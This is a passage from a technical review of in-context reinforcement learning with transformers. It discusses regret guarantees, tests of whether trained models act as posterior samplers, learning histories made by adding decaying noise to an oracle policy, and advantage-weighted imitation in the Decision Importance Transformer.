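Lin, Bai and Mei tested the mismatch on five-armed bandits with rewards of 0 or 1. They trained models on optimal-action labels, with 0%, 10%, 50% or 100% of the context data coming from Thompson sampling and the rest from a uniformly random player. Regret was higher when less of the data came from Thompson sampling. The model trained with only random-player context data kept up with Thompson sampling for about the first 30 pulls and then fell behind.

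Even a small share of suitable training records limits $\mathcal R$. If one record in ten comes from Thompson sampling, every record that Thompson sampling could produce is at least a tenth as common in training as it would be under Thompson sampling alone, so $\mathcal R$ can't exceed 10. A small share of suitable records may also help explain why Lee and colleagues' bandit model kept up with Thompson sampling for 500 pulls. Their random player sometimes strongly favoured one arm, so some training records resembled those of an agent that has settled on an arm.

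*Understanding the Training and Generalization of Pretrained Transformer for Sequential Decision Making*, by Wang, Pan and colleagues, points out that an exponentially large $\mathcal R$ makes the regret bound uninformative. They propose starting training on ordinary records. Later, the current transformer generates two-thirds of each new batch, which is labelled with optimal actions, and the policy that collected the original data generates the rest.

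The model's errors shape its next training data. Wang and colleagues argue that a sufficiently expressive model still won't oscillate, because the best prediction for a given record is the same regardless of what produced it. New records change only which cases the model trains on. The researchers saw no instability in their experiments.

### Numerical actions and the wrong kind of average

Posterior sampling also depends on the loss. The log-probability loss makes a model spread its predictions over the possible best actions. When actions are numbers, researchers often minimise the squared error instead, as Beaussant and Mounsif did for robot control. Wang and colleagues show that with optimal-action labels, the prediction that minimises this error is the average of the possible best actions.

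That average can be useless as an action. Suppose the agent can choose any number between −1 and 1, and its mean reward is $w$ times that number, where $w$ is 1 in half of the tasks and −1 in the others. The best action equals $w$, so the average of the best actions is 0. Choosing 0 gives a mean reward of 0 and no evidence about $w$, so the model will choose 0 forever and average 1 less reward per round than the best action. An agent that sampled would try 1 or −1 and soon learn which was right.

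Wang and colleagues prove that some linear bandits and pricing problems have this property, but they didn't observe the failure in trained transformers. They suggest that the transformer's errors act as exploration. In the example above, a model that chose 0.01 instead of 0 would get a little evidence about $w$ each round, so it can do better than a perfectly fitted model. Flow matching, which Polubarov and colleagues used, also avoids the problem in principle.

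### Representing an algorithm and learning it

The error bound takes for granted that some network in the class comes close to $\bar E$. Lin, Bai and Mei prove this for three algorithms by constructing suitable weights:

- LinUCB for linear bandits, in a version that chooses randomly but strongly favours the arm with the highest score. The network needs about $\sqrt T$ layers, which estimate the weights of the arms' features by a fast form of gradient descent.
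- Thompson sampling for linear bandits, also with about $\sqrt T$ layers. The network must also compute the square root of a matrix, which it needs for the spread of the posterior.
- UCB-VI, which extends UCB to tasks with many states by adding exploration bonuses to its reward estimates and planning with the result. Again the version is slightly randomised. For episodes of $H$ steps, the network needs $2H+8$ layers.

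For Laskin and colleagues' standard Dark Room (81 squares, 5 actions and 20 steps), the UCB-VI construction has 48 layers and an embedding width on the order of 650,000. Their trained transformer had 4 layers and a width of 64, so it is too small to contain that construction. A smaller network might still implement UCB-VI in some other way, or use a simpler method that works in Dark Room.

A proof that suitable weights exist is no reason to think that training will find them. Gradient descent lowers the loss step by step from a random start, and many different networks can fit the training records equally well but behave differently on other data. The error bound assumes that training finds the weights with the lowest loss, so it does not address this problem. Lin, Bai and Mei also note that their constructions work on every possible input, whereas the guarantee for a trained model holds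 only under the training distribution.

Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, prove what they call the first convergence guarantee for in-context reinforcement learning. They study *SARSA*, which predicts the future reward of a state-action pair as a weighted sum of its features $\phi$ and corrects the weights $\mathbf w$ after each batch of $n$ steps:

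$$\mathbf w_{\text{new}}=\mathbf w+\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i}\delta_i\,\phi_i,\qquad \delta_i=r_{i+1}+\gamma\,\mathbf w^\top\phi_{i+1}-\mathbf w^\top\phi_i$$

The error $\delta_i$ is positive when a step turned out better than predicted, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. One layer of linear attention, which omits the usual softmax, can do this calculation exactly. The input has one column per step, containing that step's features and reward, and a last column containing $\mathbf w$. Comparing the last column with column $i$ gives $\delta_i$. The layer then multiplies $\delta_i$ by $\alpha\phi_i$, averages over the steps, and adds the result to $\mathbf w$.

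Liang and Lai train the layer to reproduce the SARSA update. Under conditions on the variety of training tasks, they prove that if the layer's weights start close enough to an exact solution, gradient descent with infinitely small steps converges exponentially fast to an exact solution. In experiments on 5,000 random tasks with 9 states and 4 actions, training also succeeded from small random weights, although they set to zero the blocks that the solution doesn't need. The learned matrices matched the predicted ones almost perfectly, and the layer performed about as well as SARSA on 100 new tasks.

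The layer's task is much easier than that of a model trained by Algorithm Distillation. The layer's input includes SARSA's current weights, its training target is the exact update, and separate code turns its output into actions. A model given only recorded actions would have to infer all of this. Versions of the layer with a single ReLU or softmax attention head fell short of SARSA, while a version with two ReLU heads matched it. No comparable proof exists for the transformers in the preceding sections.

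### Two tests for posterior sampling

Wang and colleagues plotted a trained transformer's decisions beside those of the exact Bayes-optimal rule and found that they matched well. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues published a stricter study, *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, and concluded that trained models may not be posterior samplers in practice.

The main tests checked whether the models had two properties that every posterior sampler must have, whatever its prior beliefs, rather than comparing them with one known posterior. These tests are lenient because a model with the wrong prior could still pass.

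For a bandit with normally distributed rewards of known variance, the posterior depends only on how many times the agent pulled each arm and the total reward from that arm. Chen and colleagues altered records without changing these totals, either by sorting the pulls from lowest to highest reward or by replacing an arm's rewards with random numbers that had the same sum. Neither change would affect a posterior sampler's choice probabilities.

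The other is the *martingale property*, which means that an agent can't expect its beliefs to drift in a known direction. Suppose an agent thinks the left arm is best with probability 0.6. If it imagines many futures according to its own beliefs, that probability will rise in some and fall in others. The average must be 0.6, because an agent that expected an average of 0.7 should already believe 0.7.

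The original Decision-Pretrained Transformer predicts only actions, so it can't simulate future rewards. Chen and colleagues therefore added two variants that also predict rewards. DPT′ predicts the best arm and its reward. GDPT predicts the next arm and reward in a record generated by Thompson sampling, which makes it a kind of Algorithm Distillation. All three were small transformers with 4 layers and a width of 32.

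| | Normal rewards | Rewards of 0 or 1 | Linear bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms | 5 | 5 | 10, with 2 features |
| Rounds | 500 | 500 | 200 |
| Training tasks | 80,000 | 80,000 | 800,000 |
| Records for the original and DPT′ | Random player | Random player | Thompson sampling |
| Records for GDPT | Thompson sampling | Thompson sampling | Thompson sampling |

Each model was trained on only one kind of record for each bandit, so the study doesn't test Lee and colleagues' claim that the choice of data collector doesn't affect what the model learns. The researchers tested the models both on records collected in advance and on records the models had produced themselves. Each test of altered records covered 5,000 tasks, and each martingale test used 5,000 simulated futures of a single starting record. The researchers tested whether the average change in the arms' probabilities was zero, at the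 0.05 significance level.

| Model | Altered records: tests failed | Imagined futures: tests failed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 56 of 56 | Not applicable |
| DPT′ | 56 of 56 | 80 of 80 |
| GDPT | 56 of 56 | 78 of 80 |

For the original model, the largest p-value among the 56 results was 0.0002, and many were below $10^{-100}$. Agreement with the theory was closest in the 15 tests of GDPT that used rewards of 0 or 1 and records it generated itself. These included the only two tests it passed, with p-values of 0.099 and 0.094. Another five had p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, which is weak evidence against the theory when one runs so many tests.

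These transformers encoded the position of each pull, information that Lee and colleagues had deliberately left out. To see whether this caused the failures, Chen and colleagues rebuilt the original model and DPT′ so that the order of the pulls could not affect them. Both then passed the sorting test automatically, but they failed every test with replaced rewards, and DPT′ also failed every martingale test.

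### How much the failures show

A tiny p-value means a difference is almost certainly real, but the difference may still be small. Suppose sorting lowers an arm's probability by half a percentage point on average, with a standard deviation of one percentage point across records. With 5,000 records, the p-value would be below $10^{-270}$. Chen and colleagues report p-values in their tables but show the size of the deviations only in plots.

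The altered records are also very unlike the training data. If a random player makes 50 pulls with continuous rewards, the chance that the rewards come out in ascending order is about 1 in $3\times10^{64}$. The replaced rewards were spread about twice as widely as real ones. An exact posterior sampler would ignore both changes, so the tests are valid. But a model could be very accurate on every record it is likely to be given and still fail these tests, and the error bound of Lin, Bai and Mei does not limit the error on such unlikely records.

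The martingale test partly avoids this problem because it begins with an ordinary record. But if the reward predictor works as Chen and colleagues describe, even a perfectly trained DPT′ would fail the test. In the earlier example, the left arm always pays with probability 0.5, and the right arm pays with probability 0.8 in 40% of tasks and 0.1 in the others. Before any pulls, a perfect DPT′ gives the right arm a 0.4 probability of being the better one. When it simulates pulling that arm, it predicts the reward the arm gives *when it is the best one*, so the simulated pull pays off 80% of the time. The correct forecast is 38%, because the arm is probably the bad kind. After one simulated pull, the average probability DPT′ gives the right arm has risen from 0.40 to 0.52.

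GDPT doesn't have this flaw because it learns from the rewards of arms that Thompson sampling pulled. Its failures with normal rewards and in the linear bandit are the study's best evidence against exact posterior sampling. But a small error in its reward forecasts could cause the drift over hundreds of imagined pulls, even if its action probabilities were nearly right.

Chen and colleagues also measured the *total variation distance* between each model's action probabilities and those of Thompson sampling. If a model gives two arms probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and Thompson sampling gives them 0.7 and 0.3, the distance is 0.1. With normal rewards and records collected in advance, the distance stayed above zero for DPT′ and GDPT, although their choices were about as good as Thompson sampling's. Some distance is expected for DPT′ because the mean rewards in its training tasks were uniform between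 0 and 1, whereas the usual Thompson sampling for normal rewards assumes they follow a bell-shaped distribution.

### What happens to the regret guarantees

Lee and colleagues' regret bounds cover a trained model only if it behaves identically to posterior sampling. In practice, an approximate match doesn't give a useful bound either. Suppose a model's action probabilities differ from Thompson sampling's by a total variation distance of 0.01 in every round. Over 500 rounds, one can pair the two agents' random draws so that they choose differently about 5 times. A worst-case argument must assume that the first different choice could spoil all the later ones. Because such a choice may well occur, the resulting bound is no better than assuming that the model gets no reward.

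In an ordinary bandit, a single odd pull rarely has such consequences. If each of the 5 choices caused a loss of at most 1 and didn't affect the others, the total loss would be at most 5. This is why GDPT can have almost the same regret as Thompson sampling and still fail nearly every test.

The measured results hold whether or not the models sample from a posterior. In Lee and colleagues' linear bandits, for example, the model had lower regret than the Thompson sampling that collected its data. Departing from posterior sampling also doesn't necessarily hurt performance. On the five-armed bandits in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, Thompson sampling did worse than UCB. The model trained on optimal actions matched Thompson sampling, as the theory predicts, and so did worse than a model trained to imitate UCB, which matched UCB.

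## Learning histories made by adding noise to a suboptimal policy

Algorithm Distillation needs a reinforcement learning run for every training task, and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer needs to be given the best actions. Zisman and colleagues tried to avoid both requirements by making artificial learning histories. They took an existing policy, made it act at random, and then gradually reduced the randomness. The resulting record looks like an agent's learning progress, although no agent was learning while it was made. The model trained on these histories earned higher returns than the best policy in its data, which plain Algorithm Distillation had not achieved.

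### How to fake a learning history

In Dark Room and Dark Key-to-Door, the starting policy is an *oracle*, a program that knows where the goal is and walks there. At each step, the agent takes a random action with probability ε and the oracle's action otherwise. It therefore chooses action $a$ in state $s$ with probability

$$P_\varepsilon(a\mid s)=(1-\varepsilon)\,\pi(a\mid s)+\frac{\varepsilon}{A}$$

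where $\pi$ is the starting policy and $A$ is the number of actions. At the start of the record ε is 1, so the agent wanders. It then falls slightly after every action until it reaches 0 and the agent plays exactly like the oracle. Zisman and colleagues keep the last 10% of the record at the final value, which made training more stable.

The rest of the method is Algorithm Distillation. Each training excerpt covers four full-length episodes, which is 80 steps in Dark Room and 160 in Key-to-Door. The researchers call the method AD$^\varepsilon$.

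In both grid environments, the model did about as well on new goals as one trained on real learning histories, but a model trained only on expert play failed to learn in context. These results show that, at least in small search problems, the records don't have to come from a real learning algorithm, a question that Laskin and colleagues' experiment with expert data had left open.

The learning histories don't have to start with fully random actions. Such actions could be dangerous for a robot or a self-driving car, so Zisman and colleagues also tried starting at ε = 0.5, which made no difference to the result.

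Watermaze has no oracle, so *In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation* trained PPO agents with a recurrent memory and added noise to them. The code's instructions have the user train one agent per goal, and the training data cover 1,056 goals. The method therefore still requires a reinforcement learning run for every training task in this environment. It only removes the need for those runs to improve at a useful pace, because the noise added afterwards sets the pace of improvement in the learning histories.

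### Better than the best policy in the data

To make suboptimal data, Zisman and colleagues stopped lowering ε before it reached zero, so the best policy in the data is the one at the final noise level. They chose that level by its return, aiming for about half of the optimal return or somewhat less.

| | Dark Room | Key-to-Door | Watermaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final ε | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.7 |
| Return of the best policy in the data | 6.36 | 1.0 | 0.52 |
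| That return as a share of the optimum | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| Return of the trained model | 14.08 | 1.74 | 0.92 |
| Gain | 120% | 74% | 76% |

The returns are averages over three training seeds, on 16 unseen goals in Dark Room and 200 test tasks in each of the other two environments. The gain reaches a factor of two only in Dark Room, though Zisman and colleagues use that figure to summarise their results. A behavioural clone trained for comparison could not handle unseen tasks, because it has no record from which to infer where the goal is.

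The paper lists the Dark Room data as 50% of optimal in its settings but as 40% in the caption of the results plot. The returns support the 40% figure. An agent that knew the goal would earn about 16.5 per episode, averaged over all 81 squares. The data's return of 6.36 is 39% of that, and the model's 14.08 is 85%. In Key-to-Door, the model earned 87% of the maximum possible return of 2.

This is a claim about final performance. There is no source algorithm here whose learning speed the model could beat.

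### The right action is still in the data

An agent with ε = 0.5 gets little reward in Dark Room partly because, after reaching a goal in the middle of the room, it steps off again with probability 0.4 at every step. But the oracle's action is still the most likely one, because the random actions are spread evenly over all five options, including the oracle's. The oracle's action has a probability of 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, and each of the other four has a probability of 0.1.

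The oracle's action stays the most likely one at every noise level ε below 1, because its probability exceeds that of each alternative by 1 − ε. At the final noise level in Key-to-Door, the oracle's action has a probability of 0.4 and each alternative has 0.15. In Watermaze, which has eight actions, the PPO agent's preferred action has a probability of about 0.39 and each alternative has about 0.09. A model that learns these probabilities correctly and then always takes the most likely action removes the noise.

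In a new room, the model first has to find out where the goal is. Ma and colleagues' formula for the best imitator covers this too, with the noisy oracle as the source. Given a context $x$, the best prediction is

$$\sum_{g}P(g\mid x)\left[(1-\bar\varepsilon_g)\,\pi_g(a\mid s)+\frac{\bar\varepsilon_g}{A}\right]$$

where $g$ runs over the possible goals, $\pi_g$ is the oracle for goal $g$, and $\bar\varepsilon_g$ is the noise level one would expect from the context if $g$ were the goal. Once the context contains a reward in Dark Room, nearly all the probability falls on one goal. The most likely action is then the move that the oracle for that goal would make.

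The suboptimal data are therefore closer to optimal-action labels than their returns suggest. In Dark Room, Zisman and colleagues' records contain the oracle's action at least 60% of the time once the noise has reached its final level, and the errors cancel out over many examples. The model outperforms every policy used to record the data, but not the oracle to which the noise was added. Whether it outperforms its data therefore depends on what one counts as a policy in the data, as it did with Lee and colleagues' labels.

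The oracle heads for the goal before it has received any reward, so a run of moves to the left in the training data is evidence that the goal is on the left. At test time the model chooses the moves itself, so they carry no such information, but a model trained on oracle records will still act as if they did. This habit could help, because an agent that has gone left three times will tend to continue left and cover new ground. (Lee and colleagues built the same effect into the modified procedure of their Theorem 1.) The habit could also send the agent back to a corner where there is nothing to find. The experiments don't separate these effects.

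### Sampled actions or the most likely ones

How much of the gain comes from removing noise depends on whether the model samples its actions from its predicted probabilities at test time, as Laskin and colleagues' model does, or always takes the most likely one. Zisman and colleagues don't state which they did, either in the paper or in the instructions for the code.

Ordinary imitation teaches the model the probability of each action. If the model then takes the most likely one, this is enough to explain the result. The remaining shortfall of about 15% in Dark Room would come from episodes spent searching, goals the agent never found, or prediction errors. An agent that always takes its most likely action can get stuck, as in the earlier bandit example, but the risk is smaller here because every step changes the context and therefore the prediction.

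If the model samples its actions, the result is much harder to explain. Every term in the formula above gives the oracle's action a probability of at most 0.6, because the noise in the suboptimal Dark Room data never falls below 0.5. Even a perfectly fitted model would therefore step off the goal about as often as the noisy oracle did, and would earn about 6.36 at best. By a rough calculation, an oracle would need a noise level of about 0.13 to earn 14.08, even if it knew the goal from the first step.

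To reach that level by sampling its actions, the model would have to be far more confident than its data justify. This could happen if it extended the trend of falling noise beyond the end of the data, or if the network's strong regularisation distorted its probabilities. But 10% of every record is at the final noise level, which is plenty of evidence that the noise stops falling there. The simpler explanation is that the model takes the most likely action, or something close to it.

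A middle course is to sample at a *temperature* τ below 1, which usually means raising every probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling them to add up to 1. At τ = 0.5, the oracle's probability of 0.6 becomes 0.9, and at τ = 0.25 it becomes 0.997. A modest change in temperature would therefore be enough to produce most of the gain, and a paper could easily leave it out of its description.

### The same effect in chess

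Zhang and colleagues, whose chess transformers sometimes outplayed everyone in their training data, proved both halves of this argument in a simplified setting. They assumed that experts label inputs drawn from a fixed distribution and that the model fits the resulting data perfectly. If the model samples from the distribution it learned, its action probabilities are the average of the experts'. Its expected reward is then the average of their rewards, which can't exceed that of the best expert.

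They also consider a single expert who gives a correct answer most of the time and a uniformly random one otherwise. This is the formula Zisman and colleagues use to add noise, applied to an optimal policy. They prove that a model trained on this expert's answers outperforms the expert at any sufficiently low temperature. The proof treats each decision separately, so it doesn't cover an agent whose actions affect which states it meets next, but the mechanism is the same.

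For the chess experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained transformers with 50 million parameters on games from the website Lichess. The input contained only the moves and result of each game, not the board or the players' ratings. Three training sets excluded players rated above 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively. Each model played 100 games against each of three levels of the chess program Stockfish.

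At a temperature of 0.001, where a model almost always chooses the most likely move, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that rating, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a lack of diversity in its training data. Choosing the most likely move works like a majority vote among the players, so it corrects only mistakes that most of them don't make.

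Uniform noise is the ideal case for such a vote because the random actions are never concentrated on one wrong answer. Chess players share some bad habits, so it is a little surprising that the vote helped weak players as much as it did. The way Zisman and colleagues made their data nearly guaranteed success, provided that the transformer could find the goal and took its most likely action.

### A policy that is consistently wrong

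The policy may be suboptimal even without noise. In Dark Room, for example, it might always walk to the square just left of the goal and stay there. Without noise, it would earn a reward only if it crossed the goal on the way. At ε = 0.5, random actions would often move it onto the goal.

A model trained on this policy's records would go to the wrong square and stay there if it always took the most likely action. Removing the noise would make it perform worse than its data. Its context would show that the square on the right gives a reward, but the recorded agent's most common move would still be back to the wrong square.

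Zisman and colleagues tried to test a "truly suboptimal" policy. They added noise to a good policy until its performance fell to half the optimal level, trained a behavioural clone on the result, and then made new learning histories by adding the usual gradually decreasing noise to the clone. The model trained on these histories did as well as the one trained on the noisy oracle.

This shows that the oracle isn't needed to make the histories, which matters in practice because people often have recordings of a policy but not the policy itself. However, a good clone of a noisy oracle reproduces the noise, and its most likely action is still the oracle's, even after more uniform noise is added. The test therefore doesn't cover a policy that prefers the wrong action.

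The Watermaze agents come closest to this case, since PPO may have learned some suboptimal behavior. The results can't show what happened to that behavior, because most of the shortfall in the data comes from noise, which the researchers set to bring performance down to half of the optimum.

### How much noise the method tolerates

Even when the policy under the noise is right, a high noise level makes it harder to recognise. Zisman and colleagues made three Key-to-Door datasets of the same size, whose best policies earned 50%, 30% and 15% of the maximum return. The 50% data gave the large gain reported above. With the 30% data, the model still outperformed the best policy in its data, but by less, and it had trouble with the door. With the 15% data, it learned to collect the key but never learned to find the door.

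If noise removal worked perfectly, all three models would have performed equally well, because the oracle's action is the most likely one in all three datasets. But each model has to estimate the action probabilities from a limited number of examples. The oracle's action is more probable than any other by 0.5 at ε = 0.5, but by only 0.1 at ε = 0.9. Detecting a difference five times smaller with the same certainty takes about 25 times as many examples.

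Zisman and colleagues suggest a more specific cause. The best policy in the 15% data has an average return of 0.3 per episode, so it rarely reaches the door, and the model may have seen too few examples of that part of the task. The model also has to learn what a success in the context implies for the next episode, and few excerpts can teach it that. Suppose the agent finds the key in 27% of its episodes and also opens the door in 3%, which gives an average return of 0.3. Then only about 9% of the excerpts will contain an opened door in any of the three episodes before the last one. In the rest, the model gets no practice in going back to a door it has already found.

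The data need to cover each part of the task often enough, but they don't need to contain good play from start to finish, because the model can assemble it from many noisy attempts. Zisman and colleagues point out that the agent seldom reached the door with the key in the 50% data either, yet the model learned to do it.

### How fast the noise should fall

Zisman and colleagues could directly control how fast the policy appeared to improve by changing how quickly the noise decreased, which is difficult to do with real learning algorithms. They used the 50% version of Key-to-Door and recorded between 200 and 10,000 episodes per task, with ε falling more slowly in the longer histories.

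The model did best with 2,000 episodes. With 200 episodes it still outperformed its data, but by less, and the gain was also smaller with 4,000 and 10,000. The researchers think that fast schedules contain too little exploration, because the recorded agent soon reaches its final skill. In slow schedules, the improvement may be too gradual to show within the model's context. Laskin and colleagues made the same argument about slow source algorithms.

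The reported rates of decay don't fit this argument well. At the best setting, ε fell by 0.000007 per step, or about 0.001 over an excerpt of 160 steps. The last episode in such an excerpt contains on average 0.03 fewer random actions than the first, which is too small a difference for any model to detect. Even at the fastest rate, ε falls by only about 0.011 within an excerpt. Within an excerpt, all the schedules would then be indistinguishable from play at a constant noise level.

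If that is right, the model probably learned to find the goal from the rewards and moves in its context and to estimate how noisy the play was, since it can't have learned in context by copying a visible improvement. These two abilities would be enough for the returns to rise at test time, because an agent that has found the goal once can go back to it, and a context full of rewards looks like a late part of the record, where the oracle's action is more likely. The order of the noise levels might then hardly matter. Training on records that each kept a constant noise level would test this, but Zisman and colleagues report no such experiment.

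The rates themselves are in some doubt because the published pseudocode lowers ε much faster, by one divided by the number of episodes after every step. With 2,000 episodes, ε could then fall by up to 0.08 within an excerpt. With 200 episodes, it would fall from 1 to 0.75 within the first two episodes and stay there, which would fit the explanation that fast schedules contain too little exploration. The reported rates and the pseudocode can't both describe the same experiment, so the best pace is known only as a number of episodes, for one environment and one context length.

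### Noise as a way of ranking

Zisman and colleagues took the idea of ordering behaviour by noise from *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019). That paper's method, D-REX (disturbance-based reward extrapolation), has a different aim, which is to outperform an imperfect demonstrator on a single task when the rewards are unknown.

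Brown and colleagues first train a behavioural clone on the demonstrations. They run it with several levels of noise and assume that every run with less noise is better than every run with more. From these rankings they train a network $\hat R_\theta$ to assign a reward to each state, by minimising

$$-\frac{1}{|\mathcal P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal P}\log\frac{e^{\hat R_\theta(\tau_j)}}{e^{\hat R_\theta(\tau_i)}+e^{\hat R_\theta(\tau_j)}}$$

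Here $\mathcal P$ is the set of ranked pairs, $\tau_j$ is the run with less noise in each pair, and $\hat R_\theta(\tau)$ is the sum of the predicted rewards along a run. If this sum is 3 for the less noisy run and 1 for the other, the network assigns probability 0.88 to the assumed ranking. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy to maximize the predicted reward.

AD$^\varepsilon$ leaves out this last step, which can take the result beyond the demonstrations. Suppose someone demonstrates running with a simulated robot, but slowly, and adding noise makes it slower still. The learned reward will probably be higher for faster running, so reinforcement learning can then find a faster gait than anyone demonstrated. Removing the noise would only recover the slow run. Brown and colleagues report that, in tests on simulated robots and Atari games, their method could significantly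 outperform the demonstrator.

They also prove a condition under which this is certain to work. In simplified form, the demonstrator's shortfall from the optimum must be larger than

$$\epsilon_\Phi+\frac{2\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty$ is the largest error in the learned reward of any state, $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards, and $\epsilon_\Phi$ measures how far the new policy's visits to states differ from those of the optimal policy. The condition is strict. With $\gamma=0.99$, an error of 0.01 in a single state raises the required shortfall by 2. It is easier to satisfy when the demonstrator is poor, since there is more room for improvement.

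Both methods assume that noise makes behaviour worse. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), which proposes a different way to learn from demonstrators of mixed skill, argues that this may not hold in more complex domains. The policy that stops one square short of the goal is a simple counterexample, because some noise raises its return. D-REX would then rank the runs that miss the goal above those that hit it, and learn to reward the wrong square. So the learned reward can help the agent outperform a demonstrator who is heading in the right direction, but it can't correct for one who is heading to the wrong place.

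### Sorting recordings that already exist

AD$^\varepsilon$ requires running a policy in the training environments with a chosen amount of noise, which is impossible with only a collection of old recordings. *Emergent Agentic Transformer from Chain of Hindsight Experience* (Liu and Abbeel, 2023) instead draws up to four recorded episodes at random from a dataset and orders them from lowest to highest return. The transformer reads them as one sequence and learns to predict the actions in the last and best episode.

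The sequence also contains a target, the return of the best episode. Like Zisman and colleagues' records, the sequence shows an improvement that never took place, but it does so by combining real episodes of different quality. At test time the user sets the target, and the model makes several attempts at the task with its earlier attempts in context. Liu and Abbeel report that their Agentic Transformer improved from one attempt to the next and competed with established offline reinforcement learning methods, even on data collected without regard to the task's reward.

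Zisman and colleagues write that a flaw in the evaluation leaves the value of the method unresolved. They refer readers to Zisman's reimplementation for the flaw instead of describing it in their paper.

Liu and Abbeel let the model play four episodes and reported the highest return among them, which would favour the method even if the model learned nothing between episodes. A policy that earns 0 or 10 with equal probability averages 5 per episode, but the best of four episodes averages 9.4. Liu and Abbeel scored the Decision Transformer the same way, which makes that comparison fairer, but for the methods without a transformer they describe running 10 test episodes and reporting a mean. It is unclear whether this is the flaw that Zisman found.

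## Replacing optimal-action labels with labels chosen by reward

Recorded rewards can expose a mistake that appears in the data more often than the right action, which removing random noise doesn't correct. The filter for learning histories used rewards only to weight whole runs, but two other methods use them to judge single actions. Both train a model to predict actions, as the Decision-Pretrained Transformer does, but they don't need optimal-action labels.

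### Weighting actions by their advantage

*In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* introduces the *Decision Importance Transformer*. For each training task it needs only a record of some behaviour policy, with rewards. It judges each recorded action by its *advantage*:

$$A^b(s,a)=Q^b(s,a)-V^b(s)$$

$Q^b(s,a)$ is the expected discounted reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the behaviour policy. $V^b(s)$ is the same expectation when the behaviour policy also chooses the first action. An advantage of +1 means that the action's expected discounted reward is 1 higher than the behaviour policy's average in that state.

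*Random Policy Enables In-Context Reinforcement Learning within Trust Horizons* (Chen and Paternain, 2024) describes an earlier version of the method that weighted each action by the reward that followed it. This favours actions taken in good situations, even if the actions themselves are poor. An agent next to the goal may collect more reward after a bad step than an agent far away collects after a perfect one. Subtracting $V^b(s)$ corrects for the agent's situation.

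The model then imitates the recorded actions with a weighted loss:

$$\mathcal L(\pi)=-\mathbb E\left[\exp\left(\frac{A^b_\tau(s,a)}{\eta}\right)\log\pi(a\mid s;\tau)\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is the task, which the model has to infer from context, and $\eta$ is a positive number that controls how much the advantages matter. In a given state, action $a$ appears in the data with frequency $\pi^b(a\mid s)$, and each appearance counts $\exp(A^b/\eta)$ times. The prediction with the lowest loss is proportional to this weighted frequency:

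$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi^b(a\mid s)\exp(A^b(s,a)/\eta)}{Z(s)}$$

where $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the behaviour policy chooses equally often between two actions with advantages of +1 and −1. With $\eta=1$, the weights are 2.72 and 0.37, and the new policy picks the better action 88% of the time. Other values of $\eta$ give bolder or more cautious policies:

| η | Weight of better action | Weight of worse action | New policy |
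|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.39 | 0.14 | 98% / 2% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.37 | 88% / 12% |
| 2 | 1.65 | 0.61 | 73% / 27% |
| 8 | 1.13 | 0.88 | 56% / 44% |

The same policy solves a second problem, which makes the role of $\eta$ clearer. In each state it maximises

$$\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}\left[A^b(s,a)\right]-\eta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^b)$$

The first term rewards good actions. The second penalises departures from the behaviour policy, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Substituting the formula for $\pi^*$ turns the expression into $\eta\log Z(s)-\eta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Only the second part depends on $\pi$, and it reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi=\pi^*$. Because $\eta$ sets the weight of the penalty, the researchers recommend a small $\eta$ for poor data, where a large departure is desirable,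 and a large one for data that are already nearly optimal. They used $\eta=1$ in all their experiments.

That may be too cautious for a policy that is consistently wrong. In the earlier example, a policy walks to the square just left of the goal and stays there, with half its actions replaced by random ones. On that square it stays put with probability 0.6 and steps onto the goal with probability 0.1. By a rough calculation with the paper's discount of 0.8, the step onto the goal has an advantage about 1.1 higher than staying. With $\eta=1$, that step gets about three times the weight of staying, which raises its probability to about a quarter. Staying remains the most likely action unless $\eta$ is below about 0.6. As with filtering, no weighting would help if the behaviour policy had never stepped right.

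### The policy-improvement guarantee

The paper's Proposition 4.2 gives a lower bound on how much better $\pi^*$ is than the behaviour policy. For a single task, with $G$ for expected discounted return, it is

$$G(\pi^*)-G(\pi^b)\ \ge\ \frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}D-\frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}M\sqrt{\frac D2}$$

$D$ is the average divergence between the two policies over the states that the behaviour policy visits, and $M$ is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the average advantage of $\pi^*$. The behaviour policy scores zero on the penalised objective above, so the average advantage of $\pi^*$ must be at least $\eta D$, which gives the first term. The second term accounts for $\pi^*$ visiting different states, where its choices may be worth less.

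The researchers point out that the bound is positive when the advantages are small. The two-action example shows how small they must be, assuming every state has the same two advantages. With $\gamma=0.8$ and $\eta=1$, the bound is −10.7, although the true improvement is 3.8. The bound becomes positive only when $\eta$ reaches about 8, which moves the policy from 50/50 to 56/44.

The condition seems to come from the method of proof. In every state, the average advantage of $\pi^*$ is at least zero, so an agent that follows $\pi^*$ for one step and then returns to the behaviour policy does at least as well as one that follows the behaviour policy throughout. The same argument applies to each further step, so $\pi^*$ is never worse than the behaviour policy, however large the advantages are. But both arguments assume that the advantages are exact and that the model knows the task.

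### Estimating advantages from a single record

In practice the dataset may contain only one trajectory per task, with no indication of which trajectories share a task. The reward that followed one action in one trajectory is a very noisy estimate of $Q^b$, so the researchers train two more transformers across all the tasks, one to estimate $Q^b$ and the other $V^b$, and subtract the second estimate from the first. Each transformer predicts the discounted return from the current step onwards, using the earlier part of the trajectory. An extra term in the loss encourages the estimates for consecutive steps to be consistent.

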